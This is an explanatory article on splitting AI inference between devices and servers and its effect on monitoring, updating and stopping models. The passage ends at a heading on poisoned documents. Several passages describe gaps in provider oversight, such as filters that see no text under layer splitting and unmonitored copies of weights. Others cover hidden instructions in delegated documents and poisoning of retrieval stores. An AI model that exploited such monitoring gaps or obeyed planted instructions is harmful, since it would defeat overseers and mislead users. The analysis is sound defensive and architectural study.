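# How AI systems are split between user devices and remote servers, and what the split means for monitoring, updating and control

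## Where the parts of an AI system can run

An AI system such as a chatbot or a coding assistant consists of several parts, which can run on different machines. Some phones now run a whole system. More often, the phone or laptop shows a text box while a computer in a distant data centre does most of the computing, and many products combine the two arrangements. Engineers usually choose an arrangement for practical reasons, such as the phone's memory, its battery life and the cost of servers. The choice also affects what the company that supplies the model can see of its use, and whether the company can later alter the model or switch it off.

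### What runs, and what can sit apart

The central part of an AI system is its model, which for most purposes is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone replaces them. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model, and running it to get an output is called inference.

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides inference into two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole input and computes lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which later steps need. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, adding each to the text, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Storing the keys and values in a cache avoids reprocessing the entire text at each step,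 but the cache grows as the text does.

The input for one request, called the context, consists of the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents or images. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, which is why Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, calls them stateless. If a chatbot brings up a conversation from last week, some program saved the text and put it back into the context.

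That makes stored memory a part in its own right, and an engineer can place five parts separately:

- the weights;
- the computation, meaning the processors that carry out inference;
- the stored memory, meaning saved conversations, files and databases that supply the context;
- the program that calls tools. A model only produces output. When an assistant edits a file, an ordinary program reads that output, carries out the command it contains and adds the result to the next request;
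- the safety stack, meaning the classifiers, filters, logs and review procedures around the model.

Weights are normally stored where the computation runs, because the processor has to read them again for every token. However, Chen and colleagues describe systems that spread one model's layers over a device, a nearby server and a data centre. Some safety measures run outside the model. At Microsoft, filters check prompts and outputs as they pass, a second system looks for patterns of abuse across requests, and employees may read the samples that it flags. These safeguards stay with Microsoft, so a copy of the weights on another machine would run without them, but it would keep any tendency to refuse requests that the model acquired in training.

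### Device, edge and cloud

The device is a machine in the user's physical possession, such as a phone, computer, car or robot. An on-device model has its weights stored on that machine and runs there.

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US standards institute's official definition, describes the cloud as "on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable computing resources". A user of a served model sends a request to such a pool and gets an answer back, but never holds the model's weights.

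The term "edge AI" needs specifying because sources use "edge" for different machines. Chen and colleagues use it for inference at or near the source of the data, by which they mean on servers that many users share, at mobile-phone base stations or on a company's premises. In *Generative AI at the Edge*, Reddi uses "edge model" for one that runs on a phone or laptop, and puts factory servers and 5G servers in an intermediate class that he calls fog or enterprise. *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, covers both users' own devices and nearby servers with the phrase "local or nearby devices". The difference matters in practice because a phone belongs to its user, while a server at a base station belongs to somebody else, who may be able to read what passes through it.

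### Why systems are split

Memory comes first, because weights that fit nowhere cannot run. The sum is short:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The parameter count that developers quote for a model is roughly its number of weights. The number of bits per weight depends on how coarsely developers round each weight, in a step called quantization.

| Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights |
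|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 6 GB |
| 3 billion | 2 | 0.75 GB |
| 20 billion | 4 | 10 GB |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB |
| 177 billion | 2.54 | 56.2 GB |

The second row matches Apple's phone model of about 3 billion parameters, described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). At 0.75 GB, it leaves room for everything else on the phone. A 10 GB model would take up most of the working memory of a phone with 12 GB. Apple keeps its newer 20-billion-parameter model in flash storage and loads only part of it at a time.

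Flash storage has raised the limit on the size of model a device can run. In 2025, Reddi reserved models above 100 billion parameters for large cloud data centres. In *Millie 2* (November 2026), Krause ran the 177-billion-parameter model from the last row of the table on an iPhone with 12 GB of working memory. The file takes up 56.3 GB of the phone's storage, close to what the formula gives. The method depends on the model being a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a small selection of the sub-networks, here about 6.7 billion parameters. Krause's software predicts which sub-networks the next layer will need and fetches them from storage while the current layer is still computing.

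Rounding can reduce a model's accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Krause's 2.54-bit version matched the original's 90.4% when both used the same attention method, while a 1.66-bit version scored 84.3%. The formula also covers only the weights. With a million tokens of context, the keys and values took up another 13.1 GB, more than the phone's whole working memory.

A model that fits in a device's memory can still run slowly. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models (2026)* attributes the speed of token generation on a device to memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read data, rather than to the processor's arithmetic speed. As a rough illustration, if a phone's memory delivered 60 GB a second and each token required reading all the weights once, a 0.75 GB model could produce at most 80 tokens a second and a 10 GB model at most 6.

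Running a model on a phone also drains the battery. In *EnerInfer*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a phone using a language model to polish text drew more than 1.38 times as much power when it ran the model itself as when it sent the work to a server. Part of that power was wasted, because the phone ran its AI processor and memory at full speed by default. Slower settings cut the power of those two components by 44% while still producing more than 10 tokens a second, about twice the pace at which people read. In Krause's one-hour test with the smaller version, the iPhone's charge fell from 75% to 40%, a rate that would empty a full battery in under three hours. Phones have no fans, so they slow their processors as they warm up. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that this can raise the total energy a task uses, because the task takes longer.

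Both remote servers and phones can cause delays. A request to a data centre has to cross a network, and Chen and colleagues note that the wait becomes longer and less predictable when the network is crowded. That may rule out the cloud for glasses that label what the wearer is looking at. But a phone is slow to process long inputs. With a document of nearly a million tokens already saved, Krause's iPhone took about four and a half minutes to process another 16,384 tokens. It wrote answers at 14.1 tokens a second when the context was short, which is fast enough for someone reading along but rather slow for an agent that has to write thousands of tokens of code.

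Whether it is cheaper to run a model on a device or in a data centre depends on who is paying. A data centre can use one copy of the weights to serve many people at once, so expensive hardware seldom sits idle. An on-device model uses a processor that the customer has already bought, and Zou and colleagues list lower costs for the vendor among its advantages. UNDP makes a similar argument for the public sector, because cloud inference fees add up when a service consists of many small queries.

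Privacy and offline use are clearer reasons to run a system on the device. Clinical notes or bank records that never leave a phone raise fewer questions under data-protection law than ones sent over a network. A cloud service also needs a connection, which many people lack. UNDP cites 2024 figures that put internet use at 83% of people in cities and 48% in rural areas.

No arrangement is best in all of these respects. Many products therefore run a small model on the device for routine tasks and send the rest to a server.

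### Location and operator

The same Anthropic model can run on Amazon's machines under different operators. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers the Claude models in two ways. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that Anthropic runs itself, processing the prompts and outputs, while AWS handles logins and billing. For workspaces created before 18 September 2026, some of the work may also run outside AWS. With the other service, Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model, and according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, nobody at Anthropic has access to the machines that do the inference. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the provider delivers its model and AWS copies it into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider gets neither the logs nor the prompts.

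When AWS (2026) announced the Anthropic-run service in May, it warned customers that their data would leave the "AWS security boundary". Anthropic now runs newer workspaces on AWS infrastructure, so that boundary must refer to who has control rather than where the computers are.

Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI resembles Bedrock, in that Microsoft hosts the models and OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts. A provider can also manage hardware at the customer's site. Google, for example, offers its Gemini models on dedicated hardware that it manages and that connects to the customer's local network. A separate, "air-gapped" version has no link to the internet or to Google Cloud, so its operator must work from inside the customer's perimeter. Classified military deployments have similar requirements. A company can also rent bare servers in someone else's building and run an open-weight model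 on them itself. Mell and Grance allowed for all these arrangements in 2011, when they wrote that either the organisation using a private cloud or a third party may run it, on or off the premises.

Contracts also affect who can see a model's prompts and outputs, even when the operator stays the same. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Bedrock customers who wanted that model had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would store them for 30 days and might have staff read them. AWS, the operator throughout, has since dropped this requirement. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS does the review and passes nothing on to Anthropic. A customer whose account forbids storage gets an error message instead of an answer,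 unless AWS has granted an exemption.

### Four cases

On a chatbot website, the browser only sends and displays text, while servers store the weights and conversations, run the model and apply the filters. If the model's provider runs those servers, it receives every prompt. But many businesses put a chatbot on their own site and rent the model through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. The site's owner, the cloud company and the model's provider are then all involved, and nothing on the screen shows the visitor which of them stores the conversation.

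The model built into a phone reverses this. Google's *About Android AICore* describes the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, a small model that summarises recordings, suggests replies and spots scam messages. The model works offline, and Google states that the personal data in these tasks never reaches its servers. Strictly speaking, the phone's owner is the operator, but the owner has less control than that suggests because Google manages the software. Google installs new versions of the model in the background, and the phone keeps the old one for up to three days in case the new one fails. Google can therefore replace the model even though, by its own account, it does not receive the personal data the model processes. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study commissioned by Google, warns that AI features under a manufacturer's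 tight control leave users dependent on a single company for updates and security.

A downloaded open-weight model removes that dependence. Krause's phone model started as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which other people had built and released. He compressed it, changed how it selects its sub-networks, retrained some of its parameters and published the result for anyone to download. None of this required the original developer to run a server or approve a change. Open-weight models can also run on remote servers. Bedrock serves some of OpenAI's, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts them from the 30-day storage of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's other models there. Anyone could run the same weights elsewhere without monitoring.

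A coding agent can run partly on a laptop and partly on a remote server. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, uses a model on AWS's Bedrock service, the program on the laptop sends the model the user's instruction and some of the user's files as context. The model returns text that contains, for example, a command to run the tests. The laptop runs the command and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats. The files stay on the laptop except for what the program includes in its requests, which can be a great deal. AWS operates the model, and the user operates the laptop, where the commands take effect. Either can stop the work, AWS by refusing requests or the user by closing the program.

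Those two halves can also trade places. On the Anthropic-run service, customers can have Anthropic execute code in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, or they can supply the sandbox themselves. In Krause's tests of web tasks the model ran on the iPhone and a separate machine carried out its actions in the browser. It completed 45 of 70 tasks, against 43 for the original model on a server. "Where does the AI run?" has no single answer for systems like these, and it is more useful to put three narrower questions to each arrangement:

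1. Who can observe its use? Reading every prompt is one level of access, and receiving only a count of requests is a much lower one.
2. Who can change the model? This includes replacing the weights, and also altering the filters and instructions around them, which can change the system's behaviour while the weights stay the same.
3. Who can stop it? An operator can refuse requests or close an account. Once the weights are on a machine that someone else controls, the provider needs that person's cooperation, or a mechanism already in place on the device.

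## Dividing the computation between device and server

When a device and a server share the work of answering a request, the data that passes between them depends on the method. It may be the whole request, intermediate results from the model's calculations, a few guessed words or some extracts from a document. This data is all the provider can observe from the server, and it determines whether the provider's filters have any text to check. Engineers use four main methods, sometimes several in one product.

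### Routing whole requests

The simplest method keeps a small model on the device and a large one on a server, and a program called a router sends each request to one or the other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs*, a survey of such systems, describe routers that choose by the type of task, the computing resources available or the expected quality of the small model's answer. A typical router works like this:

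1. It receives the request before either model has produced anything.
2. A lightweight scoring program estimates how well the small model would do.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the request stays on the device. Otherwise the router sends it to the server, along with its context.

In some systems the small model answers first, and the router forwards the request only if confidence in that answer is low. This gives the router better evidence, but the user has to wait for both models on hard requests.

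The threshold sets the trade-off between cost and quality. If 60% of requests stay on the device, the provider's server bill falls, though probably by less than 60%, since the requests that go to the server are harder and tend to need longer answers. Li, Wang and colleagues credit routing with speed, simplicity and very little communication. Their main criticism is that each request goes entirely to one model or the other, so if a hard question looks easy, the small model answers it badly and the large model is never used.

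When the router runs on the device, the server receives only the requests sent to it. These are mostly difficult ones, so monitoring on the server covers a skewed sample, and any check on the easy requests has to run on the device. If the first four messages of a conversation stay on the phone and the fifth goes to the server, the app normally has to send the earlier four as context, so the provider's filters can check those four only after the small model has answered them. A router on the server receives every request, including those it hands back to the device.

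### Splitting a network by layers

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. An engineer can cut the stack at any point, run the first layers on the device, send their output to a server and run the remaining layers there. The numbers sent to the server are called "intermediate values" here, and other names for them include activations and hidden states.

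Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017), in *Neurosurgeon*, treated the choice of cut as a problem of minimising time. For a network of N layers with a cut after layer j, the total is:

T(j) = device time for layers 1 to j + D(j) ÷ B + server time for layers j + 1 to N

D(j) is the size of layer j's output, and B is the upload speed. At j = 0 the device uploads the raw input and the server does everything, while at j = N the device does everything. The Neurosurgeon software estimated the layer times from measurements needed only once for each type of device and server. At run time it used the current upload speed and server load to calculate T for every possible cut, then chose the cut with the smallest T. It found the best cut in 44 of 48 combinations of neural network, processor and wireless connection.

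Image networks of that period often ran fastest when split in the middle, with the device computing the early layers and the server the rest. Kang and colleagues ran an image classifier called AlexNet on a 152 KB picture. Uploading the picture over 4G took 180 milliseconds, and the server then processed it in 6. The mobile device's own graphics processor took 81 milliseconds, with no upload. AlexNet's early layers are fairly quick to compute, while its slowest layers come near the end, when the data is smaller than the original picture. Over Wi-Fi, splitting the network just before those slow layers took half as long as sending the picture to the server. Across eight networks, Neurosurgeon was on average 3.1 times as fast as sending everything to the server.

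Language models don't have this shape. Even in 2017, the speech and language networks in the test produced about the same amount of data at every layer, and Kang and colleagues found that the only cuts worth making were at the very beginning or the very end. In a modern language model, each layer puts out one list of numbers per token, and the lists normally have the same length throughout. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a model with 4,096 two-byte values per token, the first upload is:

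2,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 16 MB

On a 20 Mbit/s uplink that takes 6.6 seconds. Uploading the text itself, which is only a few kilobytes, would take a few thousandths of a second. Compression helps, and *RAC* (2026) proposes a method designed for these values. Even at four bits per value, though, the upload would take 1.6 seconds.

After the prompt has been processed, the device sends the values for one token at a time, about 8 KB per token. Bandwidth then hardly matters, but every new token needs a round trip. Younesi, Najafabadi Samani and colleagues (2025) put the round trip to a cloud server at 50 to 200 milliseconds in *Splitwise*. That delay would limit output to between 5 and 20 tokens a second, however fast the two machines were.

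D(j) is the same wherever the cut falls inside the model, so a deeper cut doesn't reduce the upload and moves work from the fast server to the slower device. With these numbers in the formula, the best cut inside the model comes right after the first layer, and it is still several seconds slower than sending the text. If speed were the only concern, a language model should run entirely on the device or entirely on the server.

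Splitwise seems to contradict this, because it was faster than a server working alone. Younesi and colleagues used it to split models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters between servers and small devices, including a Samsung phone. It cut the time within which 95% of requests finished by 53% to 61% compared with the server alone. The software divides the work inside each layer as well as between layers, compresses the values at the boundary, and changes the division when the network slows down or requests start to queue. The simple sum leaves out queues, which may well be what makes the slowest requests slow. The models were GPT-2 and early versions of LLaMA, already old at the time, so the gain may not be the same size for current models.

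A language model can be split for better reasons than speed. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) gives three: the device needs far less memory because it stores only the first few layers, the provider keeps most of the weights so a customer cannot copy the whole model, and the user's text never leaves the device. The last reason, privacy, is weak. Keeping most of the weights also gives the provider firm control over the model, because the first few layers are useless without the rest and the provider can stop the model by no longer answering. Neurosurgeon did not give the provider this control, since the phone and the server each stored the complete network.

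### What the intermediate values reveal

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, under mild conditions, no two different inputs to a standard language model produce the same sequence of intermediate values at its last layer. The values therefore carry the same information as the text. Designers of split systems have often relied on these values looking meaningless, but in principle someone with the model's weights could recover the text from them. This kind of proof doesn't establish how hard that is in practice.

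Fan and Wang found that a server can fairly easily reconstruct a user's prompt from the values the device sends, even while following the rules of the split. In their tests, the device ran the first five layers. They tested ten models with up to 30 billion parameters, using general questions and questions that patients had asked doctors. They recovered more than 98% of the prompt tokens for each of the six Qwen3 models and at least 92% for the others. The work took minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

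The result holds only if the server's operator knows the weights of the layers on the device. This will usually be true in a commercial service, because the provider supplied those layers.

The obvious defences against reconstructing prompts from the values a device sends did poorly. Fan and Wang tried setting the smallest values to zero before sending them, using two small models from different families. With 70% of the values set to zero, between 70% and 93% of the tokens in the reconstructed prompts were still correct. Random noise could stop the reconstruction, but only when it was strong enough to ruin the model's answers too. Running more layers on the device made the reconstruction less accurate, but only gradually. In tests on general questions with half the values set to zero, moving from two layers to seven lowered the share of correct tokens from almost 100% to 78%, and a prompt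 with a fifth of its words wrong is often still readable.

Researchers proposed several better defences in 2026. Fan and Wang's own, PriPert, also adds noise, but calculates its direction to mislead a reconstruction as much as possible while disturbing the server's output as little as possible. In their example, the user asks why some people enjoy being scared. At PriPert's strongest setting, the reconstructed prompt was gibberish but the model still answered sensibly, whereas random noise at its strongest setting ruined both the reconstruction and the answer. Fan and Wang report only a small loss of task performance. The results are promising, but the values must still carry enough meaning for the server to answer, and the defence may not work against later reconstruction methods.

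In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues describe a design in which the device keeps some privately adjusted components and never shares their weights with the server. This gives the operator less information for reconstructing the user's input, but the researchers state that it is not a formal guarantee. Their system also encrypts values in transit, which protects them from eavesdroppers on the network but not from the server, since it has to decrypt them to compute with them. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys more demanding measures. Some systems run the sensitive operations inside protected hardware. Others use cryptography to compute on data that stays hidden, which Fan and Wang consider too slow for phones and similar devices.

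Layer splitting prevents a provider from running an ordinary prompt filter on the server, because the filter needs text and the server receives only intermediate values. The provider could reconstruct the prompt, which would defeat the purpose of the split, or perhaps train a classifier to work on the intermediate values directly. Whether it can check the answers depends on where the last layers run. In Fan and Wang's arrangement, the server picks each output token, so an output filter works as usual. In the arrangement that *RAC* describes, the device runs both the first and last layers, so a text filter on the server has no text to check. The remaining safeguards are any checks that run on the device and the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests.

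### Drafting and checking

A large language model normally has to run once for every token it produces, and it spends much of each run reading its weights from memory. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a way to get several tokens from one run. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all at once. Checking is faster than generating because the predicted tokens are already available, so the large model can process them in parallel.

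With γ guesses per round, the procedure is:

1. The draft model produces γ tokens one after another. Call the probability that it gave to a token x q(x).
2. The large model processes the text and all the guesses in a single run, which yields its own probability, p(x), for each guess.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each guess with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). It always keeps a token that the large model rates at least as likely as the draft model did.
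4. At the first rejection it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts every guess, the same run of the large model supplies one extra token.

The rule leaves the large model's output statistically unchanged, as an example with a two-word vocabulary shows. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, while the large model gives each 0.5. The draft model proposes "cat" 80% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.5/0.8, so "cat" is proposed and accepted in 50% of cases. The draft model proposes "dog" in another 20% of cases, and the software always accepts it. In the remaining 30%, the software rejects "cat" and always replaces it with "dog", because "dog" is the only word to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. "Dog" therefore also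 comes up 50% of the time, which matches the large model's probabilities.

How much this saves depends on α, the average probability that the software accepts a guess. Every run yields at least one token. It yields a second if the first guess passes, which has probability α, and a third if the first two pass, which has probability α² if the guesses are independent. The expected number of tokens per check is therefore:

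1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

For α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the formula gives about 3.4 tokens per check. Some pairs of models do much worse. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured an average acceptance rate of 0.54 when a model with 1 billion parameters drafted for one with 7 billion, for which the formula gives 2.1 tokens per check. The rate was 0.57 for chat and 0.52 for mathematics. It also varied so widely from token to token that most guesses must have been nearly certain to pass or nearly certain to fail, so the formula's assumption of independence is only approximate.

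Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model run two to three times as fast in this way. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that an 80% acceptance rate would let a provider serve 66% more tokens with Llama 3 70B, and twice as many with Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token.

Those gains depend on the two models running side by side. When the draft model is on a phone, each check requires a network round trip. Suppose that the phone drafts 80 tokens a second, the round trip takes 50 milliseconds and the large model takes 25 milliseconds per run. Drafting four tokens takes 50 milliseconds, so each cycle of drafting and checking takes 125 milliseconds and yields 3.4 tokens on average, or about 27 tokens a second. The server on its own would produce 40 a second and could stream them without waiting for the phone, so in this example the user loses speed.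 The provider still benefits, because its large model runs once for every 3.4 tokens instead of once for each token.

The replacement draw also requires the draft model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With 262,144 possible tokens at two bytes each, the list is half a megabyte and takes another 0.2 seconds to send on the 20 Mbit/s uplink. A device can avoid sending it by always guessing the draft model's most likely token, because q is then 1 for that token and 0 for all the others.

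Drafting on the device makes more sense when combined with layer splitting, which needs a round trip for every token anyway. Li, Liu and colleagues combine the two and report up to 46% less time per token than with layer splitting alone. Their server never receives the prompt as text, but it does receive the answer, because the device sends back each token it has chosen along with its next guesses.

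In ordinary speculative decoding, by contrast, the server needs the entire conversation to calculate p. It also receives the phone's guesses, including rejected ones that the user never sees. The provider's filters therefore have as much to check as if the phone had done no work. The large model's safety training also keeps its effect, because any token that the model gives zero probability is always rejected. Speculative decoding is therefore the easiest of the four methods to monitor and the least private.

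### Delegating the reading

The last method lets a large remote model direct the work without reading the material. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) studied questions about long documents: company accounts, medical records and scientific papers. A typical task was to calculate a ratio from the chip maker AMD's annual report. The document stays on the user's computer, where a small model can read it. The remote model, OpenAI's GPT-4o in most tests, receives only the question.

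At first they simply let the two models chat until the remote one had an answer. Two weaknesses of the small model held this back. It handled instructions with several steps badly, and its performance on a simple task of finding information fell by 13% as the text grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000. Their second design, called MinionS, avoids both problems by breaking up the work:

1. The remote model writes a short program that cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a simple instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015.
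2. The user's computer runs the program. Fewer than fifteen lines of code can create hundreds of these small jobs.
3. The small model does the jobs in parallel. For each one it returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or abstains if the piece contains nothing relevant.
4. The computer discards the abstentions and sends the remaining results to the remote model, which either gives a final answer or starts another round.

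These were the average results over the three kinds of document, at GPT-4o's prices in January 2025:

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Remote cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Llama 8B alone on the device | 44.4% | none |
| Chat between the two | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| MinionS with the same two models | 70.9% | $0.042 |

Narayan and colleagues report that the chat kept 87% of the score of the remote model, GPT-4o, at about a thirtieth of the cost, while MinionS kept 97.9% at 5.7 times lower cost. These percentages slightly overstate the chat's benefit, because the small model could already answer 44% of the questions alone. The chat closed about two thirds of the gap between the two models, and MinionS closed about 95%. The benefit was largest for weak local models. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters got 14% right by itself and 67.6% with GPT-4o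 directing it.

The costs leave out the user's hardware and electricity. Narayan and colleagues did not measure delay in detail, but they calculate that in some important cases the answer would take at most five times as long. The models are more than two years old, and newer small models should do better if the earlier trend has continued. With the best models available each year, MinionS would have scored 26% in 2023 and 66% in 2025.

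Delegation sends far less text to the server. In a test on summarising novels, the remote model read about 11,500 tokens instead of 108,000. But the text sent is chosen for its relevance to the question, and in a medical record the relevant passages may well be the most private ones. Narayan and colleagues leave privacy out of their study and suggest combining MinionS with other privacy-protection techniques.

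The provider's filters can check the question, the program, the returned results and the final answer, but not the document or the small model's work on it. A malicious instruction hidden in the document would therefore reach the small model without passing through any of the server's safeguards. The server also has some control over the user's machine, which runs the program the server writes. The user has good reason to run that program in a sandbox that can open only the document. If the provider refuses further requests, the small model can continue alone, at 44% accuracy instead of 71%.

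### Apple's five models

Apple's third generation of models, announced in June 2026 and built in collaboration with Google, relies mainly on routing. Apple describes two models for devices and three for servers:

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General tasks, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On more powerful devices | Expressive voices, dictation and apps, with 20 billion parameters |
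| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | General tasks beyond the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and work with tools |

All three server models run on Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple designed so that even Apple cannot read the data. The device's hardware limits what can run locally. The strongest local model needs at least an iPhone 17 Pro or certain iPads or Macs, according to Dennis Krause's article *Apple Foundation Modelle* (2026) on the German news site ComputerBase.

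Core Advanced, which keeps its weights in flash storage, uses between 1 and 4 billion of its parameters at a time, depending on the feature (the voices use 1 billion). Like the iPhone model in Millie 2, it consists mostly of sub-networks called experts. A small part of the model that is always in memory reads the prompt, chooses a set of experts and loads them, then revises the choice from time to time as the model generates its answer. Apple considers flash storage too slow for conventional designs, which choose new experts for every token.

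Apple promised a technical report for later that summer, but the most recent full report appears to be *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, which covers the 2025 generation. Much of the detail about how Core Advanced runs comes from outside Apple. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) monitored a MacBook's file reads, memory, power use and system log without opening the model, since Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. He found a 4.95 GB expert file, or about 2 bits per weight. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety checks occupied 2 GiB of memory, against roughly 15 GiB for an open model of similar size. But Apple's model came last of the four he tested on mathematics, and Apple's own developer guide advises against using it for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

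Simon also found a very small draft model, whose name suggests that Apple uses speculative decoding. Here both the drafting and the checking happen on the Mac, so the method saves time without sending anything to a server.

Routing is partly manual because an outside developer's app must itself choose the server model when a request is too hard for the device. The developer therefore decides which of the user's requests leave the device, and Apple receives nothing from those that stay.

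Much of the safety filtering therefore has to happen on the device. Simon identified two safety models with 300 million parameters each, one of them for images. Judging by their names, they screen requests before the main model runs. The log also contained references to a list of forbidden output tokens and other checks on the answer. These safeguards run separately from the main model and took up about a third of the 2 GiB. They can check both the request and the answer, which a server-side filter could not do for a request that never leaves the Mac. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple, so Apple's staff could not review a suspicious series of requests afterwards, as Microsoft's reviewers can.

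## Fetching data from memory the device does not hold

A model that runs entirely on a phone may still need data from a server. Its weights don't contain today's train times, a company's staff handbook or notes from a conversation on another device. Software can fetch such data from remote memory (data stored outside the user's device) and add it to the model's context. Whoever runs the remote memory then has some influence over the model's answers and can often tell what the user asked about, even without access to the model.

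### Weights, context and remote memory

A model can draw facts from its weights or from its context. Training spreads what the model knows across billions of weights, which nobody can edit like a document, and that knowledge stops at the date of the training data. The context contains text word for word, but only for one request. Remote memory keeps text between requests and can hold millions of documents, far more than fit in any context. Software picks out a few passages for each request.

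The distinction may also matter in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT, and OpenAI claims fair use, an exception in US copyright law. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation argues that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

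The most common form of remote memory is a searchable collection of documents. The collection might be a company's files, a set of medical guidelines or a large part of the web. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program searches the collection for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name in 2020.

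Assistants also save notes about their users. If someone mentions a nut allergy while asking for a recipe, the software can store that fact for later conversations. Agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools, may save records of past tasks and consult them when a similar one comes up.

A third form is a live connection to a data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI programs to such sources. A program called an MCP server provides access to a calendar, a database or a code repository and lists the operations it supports. The model requests one of these operations in a set format, and the server returns the result as text. An MCP server can run on the user's own laptop, so the word "server" does not indicate where the data is. Many of these connections also let the model change data, such as a calendar entry.

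### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks an assistant on a phone, "How many days of leave can I carry over?" The staff handbook is on the company's server. With RAG, the request could go like this:

1. Before any question arrives, the company's software cuts the handbook into passages and computes an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers, and the model that produces it gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
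2. The phone computes an embedding of the question, using the same embedding model, and sends it to the server.
3. The server compares it with the stored embeddings and finds the closest ones.
4. The server returns the passages that belong to them.
5. Software on the phone adds the passages to the context, and the phone's model writes an answer.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The server multiplies two embeddings number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of the embeddings' lengths (the length is the square root of the sum of the squares). The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three, and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0). All the embeddings here have length 1, so the server can skip the division.

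| Passage | Embedding | Sum of products | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused holiday | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| Sick pay | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 | 0.36 |
| Parking | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

The server returns the passage on unused holiday, which allows staff to move five days into the next year, and the model answers "five". The search matches meanings rather than words, so it can find this passage even if it contains neither "leave" nor "carry over".

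In this arrangement, the company running the server receives the question's embedding and knows which passages the server returned, but it doesn't receive the answer. If the phone sent the question as text for the server to embed, the company would also have the question's exact wording.

A high similarity score means only that a passage is about the right subject. Last year's handbook or a forged page would score just as well as this year's handbook.

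### Corrections without retraining

If the company raises the limit to ten days, someone edits one passage, the software recomputes one embedding, and the next employee who asks gets the new answer. This works on every phone that uses the store, including phones with an old model. Putting the same fact into the weights would require retraining the model and sending a large file to each device. Remote memory therefore gives a provider some control over on-device models that it cannot easily change.

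Updating a passage on the server gives only limited control over a model's answers. A phone without a connection can't fetch the new passage, so its model has to use its weights or a saved copy of the old one. Even with the new passage, a model may answer from what it learned in training instead. A new passage can also correct a fact, but it won't make the model better at arithmetic.

The same mechanism is also the main security problem. An intruder who changes the limit to fifty days misleads every employee who asks, and someone inspecting the phones would find the model's weights unchanged. Often an attacker doesn't need to break in, because many stores draw on sources that outsiders can write to. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) singles out planted false content as a serious threat to RAG because anyone can put fake news into Wikipedia or on a public web page. Two other kinds of attack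 it describes, on the search and on the prompt, generally need more access.

### Experiments with poisoned documents

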